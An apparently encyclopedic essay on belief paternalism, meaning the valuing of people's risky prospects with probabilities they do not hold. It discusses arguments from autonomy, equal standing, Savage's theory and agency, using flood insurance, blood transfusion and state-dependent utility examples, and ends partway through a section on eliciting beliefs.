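# Belief paternalism: valuing people's prospects with probabilities they do not hold

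## What it means to value a prospect with someone else's probabilities

Belief paternalism is the practice of judging how good a risky option is for someone using that person's own preferences but probabilities they do not hold. Suppose a hydrologist thinks a riverside house is much more likely to flood than its owner does. The hydrologist can accept the owner's priorities and still conclude that she would be better off with the insurance she has turned down. Philosophers and welfare economists, who study how to measure the effects of policies on people's well-being, disagree about how much weight that conclusion deserves. Some defend the sovereignty of beliefs, the view that anyone valuing a person's prospects should use that person's own probabilities, however mistaken they look to others. Others reply that the owner's beliefs do not affect whether the river floods, so an estimate of her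 welfare should use the best available estimate of the chance of a flood.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A homeowner whose credence in a flood this year is 0.05 thinks a flood is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty. A prospect is an option whose outcome depends on facts not yet known. Going without flood insurance is a prospect because its outcome depends on whether there is a flood.

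To compare prospects, decision theorists give each possible outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the person wants that outcome. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let s stand for a possible state of the world (flood, no flood), p(s) for the person's credence in that state, and u for the person's utilities. Then:

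Value at the person's credences = sum over all s of p(s) × u(outcome in s)

An evaluator is whoever judges how good the prospect is for the person: a planner, a doctor, a trustee, an AI system. If the evaluator has different probabilities, q(s), a second valuation is possible:

Value at the evaluator's probabilities = sum over all s of q(s) × u(outcome in s)

The utilities are the same in both lines. Only the weights have changed.

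Both p and u are derived from a person's preferences, at least in the theory that economists treat as standard. Mongin and Pivato describe two versions of it in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, and derived a person's utilities from her preferences among lotteries. In 1954, Leonard Savage started without any probabilities, as someone betting on a horse race does. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities and a utility function. His theorem determines the probabilities uniquely but leaves open the zero and the unit of the utility scale, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem gives different people no reason to share their probabilities,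 so p and q can differ without anyone violating an axiom.

### A house by the river

The owner has wealth of 100, in thousands. Without insurance, a flood would leave her with 25. Full insurance costs 12, leaving her with 88 whether or not there is a flood. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, so it is 10 if she keeps all 100, 5 if she is left with 25, and about 9.38 if she insures.

The owner's credence in a flood is 5%, so going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75. This is higher than the 9.38 from insuring, so she declines the policy. The evaluator puts the chance of a flood at 15%. With that probability and the owner's utilities, going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 = 9.25, which is lower than that of insuring.

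The utility scale has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell from the gap between 9.75 and 9.38 how much is at stake. Economists therefore use the certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money a person would find exactly as good as a given risky prospect. Here, squaring the expected utility gives the certainty equivalent, because the utility function is a square root.

| | At the owner's 5% | At the evaluator's 15% |
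|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, uninsured | 9.75 | 9.25 |
| Expected utility, insured | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| Certainty equivalent, uninsured | 95.06 | 85.56 |
| Certainty equivalent, insured | 88 | 88 |
| What insuring does for her | a loss of about 7.1 | a gain of about 2.4 |

So the same policy costs her about 7,100 if we use her own probabilities and is worth about 2,400 to her if we use the evaluator's, though her wants are the same in both cases.

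The two options tie when 10 − 5p = 9.38, which puts the break-even credence at about 12.4%. Someone with this owner's utilities should insure above that figure and go without insurance below it. A disagreement about the chance of a flood changes the verdict only if one estimate is above 12.4% and the other is below. An evaluator who put the chance at 10% would think the owner had underestimated it by half but would still endorse her decision, because going uninsured would then have a certainty equivalent of 90.25, against 88 for insuring. The evaluator who puts the chance at 15% could be wrong about that figure and still be right that the owner should insure, as long as the true chance is above 12.4%.

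### The definition

Belief paternalism means valuing a person's prospects using their own utilities but probabilities they do not hold. In the notation above, the evaluator keeps u and replaces p with q.

The definition does not require q to be better than p, so it also covers an evaluator who takes flood probabilities from an astrologer. In practice, evaluators substitute probabilities they think are more accurate, and the case for or against doing so depends largely on whether they are right.

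The person need not be irrational, either. The owner, for example, may have reasoned impeccably from thirty dry years. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) analyse how a planner should design the options open to people whose decision-making falls short of a rational standard, and they count acting on inaccurate probabilities as one such shortfall. But as they acknowledge, Savage's theory makes no reference to an objective reality, so by its standards a gap between someone's credences and the objective chances is not a defect of rationality.

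The literature has no settled name for the practice. The closest match comes from *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich 2009), which describes a society whose citizens wrongly believe their drinking water is contaminated. It calls an official "populist" if he maximises welfare computed with the citizens' beliefs, and "paternalistic" if he computes it with his own. Philosophers of economics more often speak of means paternalism, which *Merely Means Paternalist* (Thoma 2023) defines as paternalism that respects what people value for its own sake while helping them take the best means to it. False beliefs are Thoma's standard example of why someone might need the help. Means paternalism is broader than belief paternalism, though, since people can also choose poor means by reasoning badly from true beliefs.

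### Replacing beliefs and replacing wants

Correcting a person's beliefs is easily confused with overruling her tastes, as the example of motorcycle helmets shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin calls a paternalist weak if she would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, and strong if she would also interfere with ends she considers mistaken. A weak paternalist may therefore correct errors about facts but not errors about values. A rider who wants above all to be safe but badly underestimates the chance of a crash has made a factual error. A rider who knows the odds and prefers the wind in her hair has not, so whoever makes her wear a helmet is overruling her tastes. Similarly, an evaluator in the flood case who changed u because he thought the owner cared too little about money would no longer be a belief paternalist.

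Attitudes to risk are harder to keep apart from beliefs. In Thoma's example, a Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, no matter how many he has already eaten, and must choose between 47 cookies for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. The gamble offers 50 cookies on average. He takes the 47 because he doesn't like to leave such things to chance, and he would still prefer the sure thing if it were only 45. His cousin, who values cookies in the same way, takes the gamble. Thoma argues that neither is irrational, and that imposing the gamble on the Cookie Monster would replace one permissible way of pursuing his goal with another, without grounds for thinking that the new way serves the goal better. Everyone in her example agrees that the chance is one half. Belief paternalism arises only if the evaluator uses a different probability. An evaluator who thought the chance of 100 cookies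 was 60% would judge the gamble better for the Cookie Monster, even given his caution.

Something similar applies to the flood example. At a 15% chance, the average loss from flooding is 11.25 and the policy costs 12, so an owner who cared only about her average wealth should refuse it even at the evaluator's probability. Insurance is the better option at 15% because this owner is averse to risk, and the evaluator has respected that. An evaluator who replaced her 5% with 15% and also valued her wealth by its amount rather than its square root would agree with her decision not to insure, while overriding both her beliefs and her attitude to risk.

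The square root could arise because each extra thousand matters less to the owner the richer she is, or because every thousand matters equally and she dislikes gambling. As Thoma points out, choices that fit expected utility theory do not reveal which. A belief paternalist does not need to know, because both are part of u and u stays fixed. Recovering u from choices that the person's beliefs have also shaped is still a serious difficulty. Beliefs are harder to separate from attitudes to risk when people's choices violate expected utility theory, for example by giving an unlikely disaster more weight than its probability warrants. Some economists treat such weights as errors in how people represent probabilities, in which case a belief paternalist would correct them. Thoma notes that the weights may instead express a considered concern for the worst outcomes, and correcting them would then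 override an attitude to risk. Choice data alone may not show which interpretation is right.

### Changing someone's mind

An evaluator who thinks the owner is mistaken might try to change her beliefs. Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's evidence or inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. A standard example is a judge who keeps evidence from jurors for fear that they will weigh it badly. Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism*, shows that the methods go well beyond withholding evidence. For example, a doctor can tell a patient something she had asked not to know, or control the order in which she hears about her treatments. Jackson also prefers "without their consent" to "without consulting them", since someone who consults you, hears you refuse and goes ahead anyway is still being paternalistic. It is less clear what the motive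 must be. Jackson points out that if the person interfering must care only about the other's true beliefs, knowledge or understanding, real cases are very rare. People mostly care what jurors believe, for instance, because they want the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. But she also sees problems with allowing mixed motives, because it then becomes unclear what is distinctly epistemic about the practice.

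An epistemic paternalist tries to change the person's probability p, while a belief paternalist leaves p alone but doesn't use it to value the person's prospect. If the hydrologist slips alarming photographs into the owner's post until she too thinks the chance is 15%, the hydrologist has succeeded as an epistemic paternalist. The two valuations then coincide, so there is nothing left for a belief paternalist to do. Openly telling the owner the estimate is much milder, and Jackson doubts that simply sharing a fact interferes with anyone's inquiry enough to count as epistemic paternalism.

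### Valuing and interfering

Most discussions of paternalism are about interference with choice. On Dworkin's analysis, a person acts paternalistically by interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because doing so will promote their good. Merely computing that the owner would gain 2.4 from a policy meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the one about motive. One can also interfere without disputing anyone's considered estimate, as in John Stuart Mill's case of the man stopped at a damaged bridge just long enough to find out whether he knows its condition.

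The flood example can be arranged so that only two things vary: whose probability goes into the valuation, and who makes the decision.

| | The owner decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner's 5%** | She compares 9.75 with 9.38 and goes uninsured. | A manager who runs her affairs while she is abroad privately thinks the chance is 15%, but leaves the house uninsured because she would have. |
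| **The evaluator's 15%** | A hydrologist concludes that she would gain about 2.4 by insuring, and leaves the choice to her. | The town council concludes the same and makes her buy the policy. |

Belief paternalism covers both columns of the table's bottom row. The hydrologist and the council make the same judgement about the owner's welfare, but only the council compels her to do anything. Someone who objects to the council's order may object to the 15% or to the compulsion, and an argument against one may not count against the other. If the council required insurance to protect its own disaster fund, the order would fall outside the table because it wouldn't rest on any valuation of her prospects.

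By Dworkin's conditions, the hydrologist is not being paternalistic. Thoma takes a broader view, on which the characteristic wrong of paternalism is a failure to defer to people on matters that are theirs to judge. She treats that failure and the intrusiveness of a policy as separate dimensions, so an act can be slight on one and severe on the other. By these measures, the hydrologist does not intrude at all but does fail to defer to some degree. In "belief paternalism", the word has Thoma's sense, and applying the label is not enough to show that the practice is wrong.

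Economists have practical reasons to consider valuation separately from interference, because they measure welfare before anyone decides on a policy. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, treats deference to people's own view of their interests as an ideal for that measurement. Even so, she discusses with approval a method that disregards some choices. Suppose a vegetarian in a cafeteria takes a worse dessert because she wrongly thinks the mince pie contains meat. An economist using the method disregards her choice as evidence of what is good for her, which does not interfere with what she eats.

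### Where the question arises

Many of the decisions that raise this question affect a whole population. Economists' standard principle for such decisions, ex ante Pareto (ex ante is Latin for "beforehand"), is to choose an option that has higher expected utility for everyone. When beliefs differ, economists usually calculate each person's expected utility with that person's own credences, so an evaluator who uses other probabilities may reject an option that everyone affected prefers.

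Public safety is the most familiar setting. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, start by observing that ordinary people often disagree with leading experts about how serious an environmental or health risk is, and also disagree among themselves. A regulator deciding how much to spend on clean water therefore has to choose among at least two probabilities of harm.

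Compulsory insurance and pensions can override people's beliefs or their tastes, depending on the reason for the rule. A government might make people save for old age because it thinks they underestimate how long they will live, or because it thinks they care too little about being comfortable at eighty. The first reason disputes a belief and the second a taste, though the policy may look the same. In medicine, a patient and her doctor can want the same things for her but disagree about how likely she is to fall ill. Manski and Sheshinski consider a similar disagreement, in which a planner must either mandate a treatment or let each person choose. People choose treatments using their own subjective probabilities, while the planner evaluates their welfare using objective ones.

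Trustees face this question in private life. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's ability to manage money and leaves her share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in her best interests. Since she had no legal claim to the money, it isn't clear that the father has interfered with her liberty. But the sibling now has to value investments on her behalf, and must decide whether to use her expectations of the market or his own. An AI assistant that compares insurance policies or treatments for a user raises the same issue, because its recommendation can depend on whether it weights the outcomes by the user's probabilities or its own.

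## Reasons to honour people's own beliefs

The hydrologist, who thinks the chance of a flood is 15%, could still value the owner's options using the owner's own estimate of 5%. Four arguments for the sovereignty of beliefs support doing so. Philosophers developed most of the premises in debates about interference, so those premises tend to apply better to the town council, which makes the owner buy insurance, than to the hydrologist, who leaves the choice to her.

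### Authority over one's own affairs

The most familiar argument starts from a person's right to run her own life.

1. A competent adult has authority over decisions that affect only herself.
2. Authority over a decision includes authority over the judgments of fact behind it.
3. An evaluator who values her prospects with other probabilities overrides those judgments.
4. So evaluators should use her credences.

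The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the first premise, which he called personal sovereignty. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes his view that a life someone endangers by his own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg concluded that the criminal law should never forbid a sufficiently voluntary choice merely because it harms the chooser. He was less strict about other policies, and thought, for example, that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. It can hardly do that without its own view of how bad smoking is for smokers.

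Mill's bridge example is a problem for the second premise. A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks we may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what you want, and the man does not want to fall into the water. In Conly's modern version, from *Against Autonomy*, the person next to you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink of the same colour. Feinberg himself accepted that a mistake of fact can make a choice less than voluntary, as when someone picks up a shaker of white poison, thinking it is salt. If ignorance can remove the protection that sovereignty gives a choice, our authority over our own affairs does not seem to extend to the facts.

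But these are easy cases, since the man would thank us as soon as he learned about the bridge. The owner of the river house may have heard the hydrologist's estimate and disagreed with it. Mill goes on to discuss the case where harm is only a danger, not a certainty. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* also quotes this part of the passage. Mill writes that "no one but the person himself can judge of the sufficiency of the motive", so we should warn him and let him go. Whether a motive is sufficient depends on how much the man wants to reach the other side and how much risk he will accept to get there, which are matters of utility. Mill does not say that the man is the best judge of how likely the bridge is to collapse, and the advice to warn him suggests that someone else may know better.

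A defender of the second premise can reply by appealing to Feinberg's analogy between personal and national sovereignty. Arneson points out that a nation may base its economic policy on delusions without giving its neighbours a right to intervene. The United States, for example, may not send troops into Mexico to stop its government from acting on a demonstrably false theory. If personal sovereignty works the same way, it protects choices that rest on false beliefs. Arneson calls this position hard antipaternalism. He doesn't hold it, but he thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly, partly because some people identify with being impetuous and would resent anyone who made them stop and check the facts.

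Hard antipaternalism has an obvious drawback, since it would require us to let the diner eat the poison. Feinberg's more moderate view also has a drawback. Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a survey of the philosophical literature, that it can justify a great deal of interference. On this view, officials may stop people just to find out whether they are choosing voluntarily, or ban an activity because people often don't choose it voluntarily. If every inaccurate probability counted as ignorance, officials could interfere with nearly all risky choices.

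I think the analogy with nations supports people's authority to decide but undermines the conclusion that we should value their prospects by their own beliefs. We can say that a country has a right to mismanage its economy only if we can say that it is mismanaging it, and that requires a better account of the facts than the government's own. Similarly, the owner may have every right to go uninsured even if the hydrologist is correct that this makes her prospects worse. Personal sovereignty is therefore a serious objection to the council's order, but it hardly counts against the hydrologist's calculation.

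### Equal standing

According to another argument, substituting one's own judgment for someone else's is wrong because of the attitude of the person who does it, which makes this a more promising objection to the hydrologist.

1. Competent adults have equal standing to direct their own lives.
2. Someone who replaces another adult's judgment about her own affairs, because he thinks his own is better, treats her as less able to direct her life.
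3. Treating her in that way denies her equal standing.
4. So evaluators should not replace her credences with their own.

Begon traces this idea through two influential definitions of paternalism. Seana Shiffrin (2000) defines a paternalist as someone who substitutes his judgment for another person's on a matter that is legitimately hers to control, on the assumption that his is better. He need not coerce anyone. On this definition, you treat a friend paternalistically if you refuse to help her put up shelves because you think she ought to learn carpentry and won't without a push. Jonathan Quong (2011) defines paternalism more narrowly, as trying to improve someone's life because of a low opinion of her practical reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as if she couldn't plan and pursue her own idea of a good life.

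Quong makes an exception for people who blamelessly lack information. They have not reasoned badly, so acting on the fact that they lack it implies no low opinion of them. If the owner has never seen the hydrologist's measurements, he can use 15% without slighting her. Quong's objection applies only if she has seen them and he thinks she weighed them badly. People who disagree about a probability have often seen different evidence, so the objection does not apply to many ordinary cases of belief paternalism.

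Even where it applies, officials can point out that they have to use some estimate. An engineer cannot choose the height of a flood wall without a probability of flooding. Begon reports a related objection from Peter de Marneffe, that governments routinely substitute their judgment for their citizens', as when they set speed limits. De Marneffe adds that this need only imply that citizens make the kinds of mistake everyone makes. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account would make impossible demands on us if we also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing in the world.

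A simpler defence of the hydrologist is that his valuation interferes with nobody. *What's Wrong With Paternalism* (Enoch, 2016) gives the principle behind this defence. As Begon explains it, we do not wrong a person by believing what the evidence strongly indicates, even when it indicates that she will choose badly. Whether she reasons well about floods is a question of fact. We wrong her by acting on the belief, because her autonomy gives us an exclusionary reason, a reason to leave certain considerations out of our deliberation instead of weighing them against others. On this view, the hydrologist and the council may both believe that the owner has misjudged the river, but the council goes wrong when it treats that belief as a reason to make her insure.

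Defenders of equal standing have a better answer to the officials than to Enoch. An official who needs an estimate could use the citizens' own, so he still owes them a justification for using his instead. Begon adds that it may be disrespectful for the state to ignore people's will even on matters as small as seat belts. Whether an official can defer to everyone depends on the decision. With flood insurance, he could use each owner's estimate for her own house. But a flood wall has one height for the whole street, so if the neighbours disagree about the river, he cannot defer to all of them. The objection is therefore most persuasive when an official overrules an owner even though he could have left the decision to her and knows she has considered the same evidence.

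### No fact to be wrong about

The arguments from authority and equal standing are compatible with the owner's 5% being a mistake. A more radical defence, based on Savage's theory, is that the 5% cannot be a mistake.

1. Savage's axioms require a person's credences to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, but do not require them to match anything in the world.
2. So two people can disagree about a probability without either of them being in error.
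3. An evaluator who wants to replace someone's credence has to show that it is an error.
4. So an evaluator has no grounds for replacing coherent credences.

The natural objection is that some probabilities can be checked against records. Suppose a shopkeeper posts parcels without insurance because she thinks the courier loses 5% of them. Her records, which she has never added up, show that it lost 150 of the last 1,000. If she gives her initial estimate the same weight as 100 parcels, 5 of them lost, then adding the records gives her 155 losses in 1,100, or about 14%. An evaluator who replaced her 5% would therefore use a number very close to the one she would reach herself by counting. It seems perverse to deny that her 5% was a mistake.

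Savage's defender can reply that the calculation assumes future parcels will be like past ones. If the shopkeeper has just changed courier, her record may be a poor guide, and no axiom determines how much weight she should give it. The assumption that the past is a good guide also matters in the flood example. If the chance of a flood is 5% each year, as the owner believes, and years are independent, the probability of thirty dry years is about 21%. If the chance is 15%, as the hydrologist believes, the probability is less than 1%. The owner's experience therefore favours her figure by a factor of about 28. The hydrologist could still be right, perhaps because new building upstream has made the river rise faster, but then he is relying on a judgment that the dry years are no longer a good guide.

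Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, gives a general reason for caution. What it is rational to believe depends on all of a person's evidence, and pieces of evidence can interact in complicated ways, so someone who interferes with other people's inquiry to improve their beliefs needs to be unusually well placed to predict the result. Joshi is writing about epistemic paternalism, but a belief paternalist should be careful for the same reason. The owner may know things about her stretch of river that the hydrologist's model leaves out.

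A track record is harder to come by for a one-off event. Suppose an exporter is deciding whether to build a warehouse that will pay off only if two governments sign a trade treaty next spring. She thinks the chance is 70% and her adviser thinks it is 40%. A signed treaty wouldn't show that 40% was wrong, because events with a 40% chance often happen. She and her adviser could look up how often similar treaties go through, but they may disagree about which treaties are similar. Testing both of them on many forecasts could show that the adviser is usually more accurate, which would be some reason to trust the 40%, though a less direct one than the shopkeeper's thousand parcels.

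So the claim that there is no error to correct is weak for repeated risks and much stronger for one-off events. Even for one-off events, it doesn't show that we should value people's prospects with their own probabilities. If the exporter's 70% cannot be a mistake because it is coherent, the same is true of the adviser's 40%, and Savage's theory has no rule for choosing between them when one person values another's prospects. We would need a further reason to use the exporter's probability, such as her authority over her own business.

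### Acting on someone's behalf

People who manage other people's affairs may have a reason of their own to use the credences of the person they act for.

1. Someone who acts for another person has authority only to do what that person would want done.
2. What she would want done depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences.
3. So the person acting for her should value her options with her credences.

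This applies to the manager who leaves the river house uninsured while its owner is abroad, if she asked him to run her affairs as she would.

It fits a lawyer less well. Suppose a client can settle a case for 40,000 or go to trial, where she will get 100,000 if she wins and nothing if she loses. She cares only about the average payout. She thinks her chance of winning is 70%, which makes the trial worth 70,000, while her lawyer puts it at 30%, which makes it worth 30,000. If the lawyer based her advice on the 70%, she would only be giving the client's own guess back to her. People often hire an expert because they expect the expert's probabilities to be better than their own, and an expert who defers to the client's probabilities is not doing what the client wanted.

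This is consistent with the argument, because the client's wish for an expert estimate is part of what she has asked the lawyer to act on. But that wish has limits. If she hears the 30%, understands it and still refuses to settle, a lawyer who settled anyway would exceed the client's instructions. And if the case depends on whether the client's brother will turn up to testify, the lawyer should probably use the client's probability, because she knows him.

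Doctors are in a similar position, as Begon's account of work by Daniel Groll helps to explain. Groll distinguishes two ways of giving weight to what a patient wants. A relative deciding for a patient who is not competent may treat his wishes as one consideration among others, even as the weightiest, since forcing a procedure on him would be distressing. A competent patient is entitled to have her decision exclude the other considerations, and she could justifiably resent a doctor who merely weighed it against them, even if he ended up following it. Groll also thinks that a doctor who operates on an unconscious patient for fear that she will refuse when she wakes is acting paternalistically, even if she would have agreed. None of this requires a doctor to accept the patient's estimate of the risks. If she thinks an operation is 50% likely to kill her and he thinks the figure is 2%, he can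 tell her that he thinks she would be better off having it, but he can't treat his own estimate as permission to operate.

A trustee may have no duty to use the beneficiary's credences. In the bequest described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the father put his daughter's share under her brother's control because he doubted her financial judgment. If her brother then invested according to her expectations of the market, he would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. She may object that her father had no right to arrange things that way, but that is a complaint about the terms of the bequest, and her brother would be following those terms by using his own estimates. An argument from mandate can therefore support using either set of probabilities, depending on who gave the instructions and why.

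### Refusing a blood transfusion

All four arguments are easier to apply to floods and parcels than to beliefs that people organise their lives around. Jehovah's Witnesses are Christians who refuse blood transfusions because they believe God forbids them. Suppose a Witness with full mental capacity will die without blood and survive with it. She scores surviving in God's favour at 100, dying in his favour at 90 and surviving without his favour at 0. She is almost certain that accepting blood would lose her God's favour, so she scores refusing at 90 and accepting at close to 0. A doctor who thinks the chance of losing God's favour is 1% would score accepting at 99. He seems to have kept her utilities and changed only one probability, as the hydrologist did.

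Ben-Moshe's distinction between internal and external standards helps to separate the two cases. We can call someone's judgment mistaken by an internal standard, meaning what she herself would judge under suitable conditions, or by an external one, such as the prevailing view in her society. A physician who gives the Witness blood because most people think her religion is false is using an external standard. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with the case of Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down in a riding fall and, a few days later, asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had considered such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who thinks the hospital should refuse is appealing to values that Mr R. has long lived by. Ben-Moshe thinks this kind of paternalism is easier to justify, especially if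 Mr R. could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. But if he talks it through over an extended period and still wants to die, his physicians should concede that this may be what he really wants.

Ben-Moshe applies the distinction to judgments of value and sets aside people who misjudge a treatment because they reason badly about statistics, but it can be extended to beliefs. The shopkeeper's 5% is a mistake by her own standard, since she would revise it if she added up her records. The owner's 5% is also a mistake by her own standard if the hydrologist's measurements would change her mind. The Witness, however, may agree with everything the doctor says about blood loss and survival. They disagree about God, and if more medical evidence and careful reflection would not change her belief, the doctor's 1% comes from an external standard.

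A Witness could still be mistaken by her own standards. She might refuse a synthetic product because she wrongly thinks it contains blood. Ben-Moshe describes a Witness who insists that he most values obeying God's will, even if he dies for it, but also that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. This inconsistency is a reason to ask whether the refusal is fully his own. A sudden change of mind is also a reason to ask whether a decision is fully the patient's own. This test can count against treatment, because a Witness who abruptly agrees to accept blood is also acting out of character.

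The apparent foolishness of a refusal is a much worse reason for doubt. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, observes that people who want to interfere often rely on a hunch that the person cannot be competent, or cannot understand her decision, because otherwise she would not have made it. If doctors could reason like this, a Witness could show she was competent only by agreeing with them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the law does override religious refusals for minors, but it can do so because they are children, without judging the belief itself.

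Arneson thinks that no right against paternalism is absolute, and that it should give way when the good at stake is enormous and the interference with a person's control of her life is slight. A transfusion would save the Witness's life, so the good is large, at least on the doctor's view of the world. But forcing it on her would be about as serious an interference as there could be, far more serious than making her wear a seat belt.

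The doctor's sum also uses the wrong score for refusal. He left it at 90, her score for dying in God's favour, although he doubts that such favour exists. He would need to know how she ranks dying for a command that God never gave, and she may never have had a reason to consider that. She might also tell him that she lives to keep faith, whichever of them is right about God. Accepting blood would then be a betrayal even at his probability of 1%, which would give him no reason to think the transfusion better for her.

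## Separating what people believe from what they want

The doctor's calculation failed because he did not know enough about what the Witness wanted. Every belief paternalist needs to know what people want. Before replacing someone's credences, an evaluator has to distinguish them from her utilities, often with only her choices as evidence.

### Two explanations of the same choice

A farmer can sign one of two contracts. Contract A pays her 10,000 if the summer is dry, and contract B pays her 6,000 if it is wet. She signs A. Perhaps she thinks dry and wet summers are equally likely and values money the same in both. Or perhaps she thinks a dry summer is 80% likely, but money would be worth four times as much to her in a wet one because her own crop would fail. In that case her utility is state-dependent, meaning the value she puts on a sum of money depends on which state of the world occurs.

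| | Money matters equally | Money matters more in a wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence in a dry summer | 50% | 80% |
| Utility of an amount x if dry | x | 0.625x |
| Utility of an amount x if wet | x | 2.5x |
| Expected utility of A and B, at her credences | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Expected utility of A and B, at the evaluator's 60% | 6 and 2.4 | 3.75 and 6 |

Only the product of probability and utility affects her choices. Here 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, as does 0.5 × 1. The two explanations therefore agree about every bet on the weather she could make, at any stakes, so watching her make more of them won't show which is right. But an evaluator who puts the chance of a dry summer at 60% should favour A if the first explanation is right and B if the second is.

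Many other combinations of probabilities and utilities explain the same choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general method for constructing them. The person's choices stay the same if we divide the utilities in each state by any positive number, multiply that state's probability by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The number can differ from state to state, and for the farmer it is 1.6 for dry and 0.4 for wet.

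The recipe also works on the house by the river. Its owner turned down insurance, apparently because she thought the chance of a flood was 5%. But an owner who agreed with the hydrologist's 15% would choose the same way if money mattered only about 30% as much to her after a flood, perhaps because she would give up the house and live cheaply with her sister. The hydrologist would then have no belief to correct, and his calculated gain of 2.4 would come from misreading what she wants. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) lists insurance, legal judgments, real estate and medical decisions among the settings where utility often depends on the state.

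### Mr Smith's bets

Savage's theorem does not rule this out, because it gives each person a single set of probabilities only on the assumption that utility does not depend on the state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply. The farmer satisfies the axioms under both explanations, and Savage's method would assign her a credence of 50% either way.

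The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage, which Jacques Drèze published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). It concerns a Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants his opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. If Smith thinks the chances are even but would enjoy money only half as much without her, the theorist will infer from his bets that he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving. If nothing would matter to him without her, the theorist will infer that he is certain she will live.

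Some kinds of state-dependence show up in a person's choices. Suppose Smith would become more cautious with money if his wife died, so that his utility is the amount itself if she lives and its square root if she dies. He thinks her death is 50% likely. Another event has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is 100, he would rather bet on that event, but if the prize is 9, he would rather bet on her death. This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms, so a decision theorist can tell that something is wrong, but the farmer's choices show no such sign.

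Savage replied that the outcomes should be described more fully. If Smith wins, his outcome is "50 dollars and the operation has failed", and he can attach a utility to that whole outcome. This may be the right way to describe what he cares about, but it doesn't reveal his beliefs. Savage's method requires preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states. One of these gives Smith "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails, which nobody can offer him.

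All the explanations predict the same choices, so an economist who only wants to predict what Smith will do can ignore the problem. It matters to a belief paternalist because he combines the utilities with probabilities that Smith does not hold.

### Imagined probabilities

Edi Karni and his co-authors looked for more evidence in preferences about imagined situations. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) tried to determine probability and utility without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) required a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under hypothetical probabilities.

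The farmer shows why this helps. Suppose we ask her to imagine that dry and wet summers are equally likely, and to choose between the contracts again. If money matters equally to her in both kinds of summer, A is still worth 5 to her and B 3, so she keeps A. If money matters more in a wet summer, A is worth 3.125 and B 7.5, so she switches to B. We know the imagined probability, so her answer reflects only her utilities. Once we know those utilities, we can work out her real credence from her real choices.

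Whether this always works depends on which comparisons people will make. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, by Karni and Philippe Mongin, points out that the 1983 system relies on an arbitrary hypothetical probability and so does not guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler's original system does, but it requires harder comparisons. Smith might have to say, for example, whether he prefers "100 dollars and the operation has succeeded" to "nothing and the operation has failed". Baccelli observes that no choice could test that preference, because nobody can choose between a world where his wife is certain to live and one where she is certain to die. He argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way, at least if the person cannot influence the events in question.

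That conclusion applies to people who maximise expected utility. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that in many other models of choice under unknown probabilities, choices often determine both beliefs and utilities. So beliefs are hardest to recover for people who fit the standard theory.

### Asking, scoring and informing

The evaluator could instead ask the farmer how likely she thinks a dry summer is, as applied economists often do in surveys. If she says 80%, he can divide that probability out of her choices to recover the utilities in the right-hand column. He has to assume that she can express her credence as a number, reports it honestly, and acts on the credence she reports. Economists began inferring beliefs from bets partly to avoid the last assumption.

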